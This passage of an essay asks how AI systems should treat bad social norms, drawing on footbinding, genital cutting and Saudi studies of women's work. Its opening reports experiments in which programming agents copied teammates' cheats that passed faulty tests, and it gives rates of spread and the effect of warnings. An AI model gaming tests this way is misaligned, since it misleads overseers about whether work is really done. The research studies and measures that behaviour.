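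Acceptance clearly mattered, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. But 68% is still high, and in another experiment 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. Vaid suggests that a cheat in the record gives agents a working method as well as permission. If so, punishing a breach in public can also teach others how to commit it, which a boycott of a dishonest miller doesn't do.

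Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled submissions from six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those who had not. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

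These experiments provide some of the best evidence for Hadfield's argument. An honest agent could post a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, which is a very mild form of enforcement. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Most of the objections to agents policing people also don't apply to agents criticising each other's work, because this exposes nobody's private life and a mistaken warning is easy to correct.

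The results raise a problem for the idea that agents should follow whatever norm prevails. The written rule in these teams forbade cheating, but the test rejected honest code and accepted cheats. An agent that inferred the norm from what its teammates did and what was penalised would have concluded that cheating was expected. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same kind of record but never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead.

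## What should an AI system do when the prevailing norm is bad?

Groups of people, like teams of programming agents, can settle on bad norms. There are at least four ways for a norm to be bad:

1. The norm is worse for everyone than another one they could have.
2. It serves some people at the expense of others.
3. Most people privately reject it.
4. It has outlived its purpose.

A norm can be bad in several of these ways at once, and the remedy depends on which of them apply.

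### Footbinding and how it ended

Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her smaller toes under the foot and kept it tightly bandaged day and night until it formed a point about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and perhaps one girl in ten died. Families who opposed the custom still followed it because they thought their daughters couldn't marry well without it. Mackie argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that these families were caught in a bad convention.

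*Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, by Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, gives a simple model that we can use to quantify the trap. The paper is about a different custom with a similar link to marriage. In the model, families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a match succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. Suppose a family gains 10 from a successful match and loses 2 by binding.

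| Share of families that have stopped binding | Average for a family that binds | Average for a family that has stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8 | 0 |
| 20% | 6 | 2 |
| 40% | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 |
| 100% | −2 | 10 |

If all the families stopped, each would get 10 instead of 8. But a family that stops alone gets nothing, and stopping is the better choice only once more than 40% have stopped.

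China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to ban footbinding in 1665, despite intimidating penalties. Another edict failed in 1847. Mackie credits reformers who began work later that century with ending the practice. They told people that no other country bound women's feet and explained the advantages of natural feet. They also formed societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

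The promise about sons was clever because it supplied husbands for the daughters, so members no longer had to rely on families who insisted on bound feet. Once a society had enough members for its children to find good matches within it, families were better off joining than continuing to bind, and each new member gave the others more choice. Education made the change easier still. If families come to see the harm of binding as 6 instead of 2, stopping becomes the better choice once 20% have stopped.

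One society, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of footbinding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. We should expect such a sudden end if footbinding was a convention. But Mackie reports an objection from the scholar Hill Gates, whose rural respondents almost never remembered hearing of any campaign against it. Gates argues that footbinding declined because factory goods replaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replies that the reformers may have influenced villages indirectly. That is possible, but the case that the pledges worked is much stronger in the cities than in the countryside.

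Mackie predicted that pledges would also help to end female genital cutting in Africa. In a later chapter, he reports that some Senegalese villages had come up with the same method without knowing of the theory, and that it had worked in the village of Malicounda. Efferson and colleagues found evidence against the theory in Sudan. If families cut their daughters only to match their neighbours, nearly every family in a community should do it, or nearly none. They studied about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities. Doctors asked the girls whether they had been cut, and photographers looked for henna on their toenails, because families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut. Only one community had a rate of 100%, and rates in the others ranged from low to high with no gap between.

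Efferson and colleagues don't deny that matching matters to some families, but they reject the simple explanation that the need to match traps a whole community in a norm. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, warned in a University of Zurich article that a public pledge may attract only the families already inclined to stop. Anyone who wants to change a harmful norm therefore has to find out what sustains it, because a method that ends one norm may have little effect on another.

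### Norms that serve some people at others' expense

Mackie doesn't think footbinding began as a custom that was bad for everyone. Emperors kept thousands of women and wanted to be sure who had fathered their children, and women who could hardly walk were easier to guard. Families who hoped to marry their daughters upwards copied the palace, and poorer families copied them. A custom that had served powerful men at women's expense ended up harming ordinary husbands as well, since their wives were less healthy and could do less work. Mackie thinks this helped reform, because ordinary men could see that they would gain from it too. (Even then, families didn't share the harm equally. The daughters bore the pain and had no say.)

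Racial segregation in the United States was harder to end this way, because many white people believed they benefited from it. A pledge helps people who all want to leave a convention together, but it gives those who benefit from the convention no reason to join. People harmed by such a norm usually have to fight it through the courts, protests or, if they can vote, elections.

### Norms that most people privately reject

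In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) suspected that pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly think that most others support a norm, helped keep Saudi women from working outside the home. Husbands there commonly made the final decision about whether their wives took jobs outside the home.

In 2017, the researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. They answered anonymously on their phones whether they thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. Then they guessed how many of the others had said yes, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. 87% said yes, but about three quarters of the men guessed too low.

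The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for Saudi women. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since.

| Outcome | Men who did not learn the figure | Men who learned it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | 32% |
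| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |

The increase in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low. The figure made no difference to the other men, which is good evidence that it worked by correcting a mistake. The study was too small to show whether more wives got jobs.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a day's work. They could make calls from home, or earn 20% more by interviewing people in shopping malls. Some of them first learned that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to do the work from 15% to 26%.

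These are large effects for a single sentence of information. But about two thirds of the men who learned the true figure still took the gift card, so mistaken beliefs were only part of what kept their wives at home. A man can think that women should be allowed to work and still not want his own wife to. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation but found markedly different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. Evidently, people can misjudge their neighbours' views on one question without making the same mistake on a closely related one.

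### Norms that have outlived their purpose

In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) found that the descendants of societies that farmed with ploughs have less equal gender norms today, with fewer women in the workplace, politics and business. They argue that plough farming influenced how men and women divided work, and that beliefs about women's proper role came from this division. They also found that among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country, in Europe or the United States, those with a heritage of plough farming held less equal beliefs about gender.

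These beliefs, whatever their origin, have survived a complete change in how people live. An ancient division of farm work seems useless to someone in an office. But age alone doesn't show that a norm is useless, as the custom of adding ash to maize illustrates.

### What happens when machines copy bad norms

In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) argue that many designers of social robots wrongly assume that norms represent good behaviour. Some of the seven troubles concern whose norms designers choose and how hard people find it to drop habits they officially reject. The most relevant here are tyranny of the majority, pluralistic ignorance, outdated norms and changes in norms caused by the robots themselves.

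If a robot follows the norm that 51% of its users vote for, the other 49% will think it behaves badly. The designers could accept only norms with overwhelming support, but some of the worst norms have been very popular. Coggins and Steinert point out that people in supposedly democratic countries generally thought women unfit for politics until the early twentieth century. The political majority in those countries also left out most of the people the norm harmed, even though women were about half of the population.

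An AI system can reinforce pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately dislike because they think others approve of it. If the system learns by watching what people do, or by asking them in front of their neighbours, it will learn the norm that many of them dislike. When it follows that norm, people see one more sign that everyone else approves. A home assistant in Riyadh that suggested only home-based jobs for wives might have reinforced husbands' mistaken belief that other men disapproved of wives working outside the home.

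Coggins and Steinert suggest using focus groups to find out whether people truly endorse a norm. That may not work if the participants fear each other's opinions, and an anonymous survey seems safer. In their national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues went further, using a method that didn't require men to reveal their views on women's work. They gave some men a list of statements, including one supporting women's work, and asked only how many they agreed with. The difference between these totals and those for a list without that statement implied that 80% supported women's work, close to the 82% who said so directly.

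Outdated norms are a problem for any system that learns from old material. Some researchers have trained artificial agents on children's stories, which may teach the agents how parents behaved twenty years ago. Regular updates would help, but the first signs that a norm is changing look just like breaches of it. The first executives to wear casual clothes to work seemed to be breaking the dress code, and it became clear only later that they were changing it. Coggins and Steinert call such people *norm entrepreneurs*. A robot risks propping up a dying norm if it ignores them and being rude if it copies them too soon.

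Machines can also change norms that nobody wanted to change. Voice assistants respond best to blunt commands, and some researchers report that regular users start to speak to people in the same way. Coggins and Steinert's evidence for this is fairly thin. In a 2019 British survey, more than half of users admitted being rude to their assistants, but that doesn't show they had become ruder to other people. The general point is still plausible. Patients may come to accept the company of a hospital robot with a perfect bedside manner as a substitute for a nurse's, even though the robot follows every nursing norm it can.

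### Five policies

Suppose an AI system runs a job agency in a town where, by custom, married women work only from home. Its designers might choose any of these policies:

| Policy | What the system does | What it needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the norm regardless | Offers married women only home-based jobs | Which norm prevails |
| Follow it unless it breaches a moral floor | Does the same, but refuses to help a husband lock his wife in | Also what the norm does to people, and what nobody may do to them |
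| Follow it but decline to enforce it | Suggests home-based jobs first, but gives any woman who asks the full list and reports nobody | Also which of its own actions work as penalties |
| Tell people what others really think | Publishes an anonymous survey of the town | What people privately believe, and what they think others believe |
| Openly press for change | Urges families and employers to drop the custom | Whether the norm is bad, what would be better and what keeps people following it |

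**Following the prevailing norm anyway** is often right for conventions that keep people safe, even when another convention would be better. People in Pakistan drive on the left, and Mackie describes a religious party there that told the pious to drive on the right. It withdrew the decree within two weeks, after several serious accidents. Sweden changed sides successfully in 1967 because everyone switched at the same hour. But a system that followed every norm would also have helped to bind girls' feet where that was the norm. Defenders of the coordination view don't have to endorse following every norm, since they never claimed that every shared norm has authority.

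**A moral floor** rules out the worst cases, but somebody has to decide how high it should be. Shared reliance can't settle this, for the same reason it couldn't disqualify a stable tyranny. A floor that forbids only violence would rule out footbinding but allow the job agency's custom. A very high floor would rule out most norms, and the system would mostly be following its designers' morality. A floor can also reflect the moral errors of its time. If a committee of respectable men had written one in 1850, it would probably have allowed them to keep denying women the vote. Most defenders of the coordination view would accept some kind of floor, as Leibo and colleagues do.

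**Following a norm without enforcing it** leaves more room for people who want to break the custom. This is hard to do, because following a norm can also enforce it. Families could enforce foot-binding without scolding anyone, simply by choosing brides with bound feet. A matchmaking system that ranked those women first would have punished the rest. The job agency's default has a similar but milder effect, because a woman has to ask for jobs that a man sees automatically.

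A defender of the coordination view may worry, as Gillian Hadfield does, that good norms will collapse if AI agents never enforce any. Designers could limit non-enforcement to norms they have reason to think are bad. But identifying those norms takes some of the moral judgement that a policy of never enforcing norms seemed to avoid.

**Telling people what others think** should appeal most to defenders of the coordination view, because it makes people's expectations more accurate and leaves them to decide what to do. The system needs a real survey on the exact question, since language models are poor at predicting from memory how opinion has changed. But if the survey found that only 20% of the town supported women working outside the home, publishing the figure might discourage the few families who were ready to try it. *Social norm change*, the introduction to a collection of research on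 the subject, notes that attempts to influence people through norms can backfire.

Information may also not be enough to change a bad norm. Mackie cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, in which 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish female genital cutting. But 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters. If they were afraid to be the first to stop, a survey might encourage them, but they would still need a way to stop together.

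Whoever runs the survey also has influence, because they choose the questions and who answers them. The main Riyadh experiment asked only men whether women should be allowed to work. A town that wanted to reconsider the custom should ask women too.

**Pressing for change** requires the most knowledge, and even experts can get it wrong. Development agencies spend millions of dollars a year on programmes that treat female genital cutting as a coordination problem, a view that the Sudanese data contradict. The people who change first also take the greatest risk. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that people who move early are often worse off for it, even when others share their reasons to change. An AI system that persuades one family to defy a custom loses nothing if the neighbours then shun the family.

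It could reduce that risk by collecting pledges that take effect only when enough families have signed. A defender of the coordination view could support this, because the families would move from one convention to another without a period when nobody knew what to expect. The system would also need tact. Mackie warns that parents will become defensive if any campaign suggests they don't love their children.

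### A power that no one gave it

Some people will object that a system which overrides norms on its own judgement has taken a power no one gave it. The townspeople didn't choose the job agency's software as a moral reformer and can't vote it out. If its judgement is wrong, it may make the same mistake in thousands of towns at once.

This serious objection also applies to some systems that follow norms. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that won't respond to commands containing swear words. Most people may frown on swearing, but the users never agreed to let a machine correct their language. The robot enforces the prevailing norm with a power that no one gave it. The objection therefore depends on how much a system controls people, whether it does so to change a norm or to preserve it.

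Human reformers often have no mandate either. Nobody in China asked missionaries to found the first society against footbinding in 1874. But the missionaries had to persuade people who were free to ignore them. By 1908, a committee of Chinese women had taken over leadership of a national society that Western women had founded. An AI system that argues openly and lets people turn the arguments off is in a similar position, although one that talks to half the town has far more influence than any missionary had. A system that misleads husbands about where their wives' jobs are is much worse, because it gives nobody a chance to disagree.

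Refusing to take part is easier to defend than either, since the system then limits only its own conduct. But if every clinic or employment agency used the same system, its refusal could suddenly end a custom. That would be welcome if the custom were footbinding, but the designers might have misunderstood a harmless ritual, and ending that would be alarming. It therefore seems best for a system to refuse on its own judgement only when the harm is grave, and to tell people it is refusing so they can challenge the decision.

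### Leaving room for reformers

The opposite worry is that perfect conformity would stop moral reform, which often begins with people their neighbours regard as deviants. Coggins and Steinert draw on John Stuart Mill, who thought popular beliefs turn into "dead dogmas" when nobody questions them. If the first few families had not left their daughters' feet unbound, other families would have had nobody to join.

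The marriage example shows how AI systems that follow the majority could help keep a bad custom in place. Families in that example start to gain from leaving the custom once more than 40% of them have left. Suppose 30% of families let an AI system decide for them, and it always does what the majority does. The 40% must then come from the remaining 70%, so more than 57% of the families who decide for themselves have to leave first. If more than 60% of families relied on the system, the others could never reach the threshold, even if all of them left.

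This doesn't mean that AI systems should break norms themselves. Most people who break norms aren't reformers, and neither was the first agent to cheat in a programming team. Reform needs people who are free to depart from a custom, and an AI system can help by doing what they ask when the departure is harmless. If the system in the marriage example followed each family's wishes instead of the majority's practice, the threshold would go back to 40% of all families.

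That solution works best when the person giving the instructions also bears the burden of the norm. A six-year-old girl had no say in whether her family bound her feet, and in Riyadh the husband chose between the gift card and the job service. A system that obeyed the family or the husband would be enforcing the custom on the person it harmed, so it would need a minimum moral standard to protect her.
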